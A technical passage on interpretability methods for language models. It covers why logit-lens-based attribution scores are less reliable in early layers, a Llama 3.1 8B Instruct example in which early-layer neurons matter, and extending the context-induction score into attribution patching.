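ARC-JSD's component scores and the context-induction score also depend on the output matrix, which makes them less reliable in early layers. Like direct logit attribution, they can miss a signal that only later layers turn into an answer. The logit lens may turn such a signal into a distribution over unrelated words, because the output matrix is suited to the final layer's vectors.

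Neurons in early layers can matter. Arora and colleagues used RelP to study how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and sorted 23 of the highest-scoring neurons into six groups by their descriptions. The "Dallas" group consisted of one neuron in layer 0 and one in layer 5. Multiplying both neurons' activations by a constant changed the model's top prediction. A search limited to the last third of the layers would have missed them.

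Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring heads were mostly in later layers, which may be partly due to the logit lens. It probably isn't the only reason, because Shi and colleagues used IG, which includes the influence of later layers on the output, and also found most of their neurons in the top layers.

The context-induction score can be extended to earlier layers by replacing the fixed direction $u_{\text{real}} - u_{\text{false}}$ with the gradient of the difference between the two logits. This turns the score into attribution patching for neurons, which covers every layer and takes about four forward passes per case.
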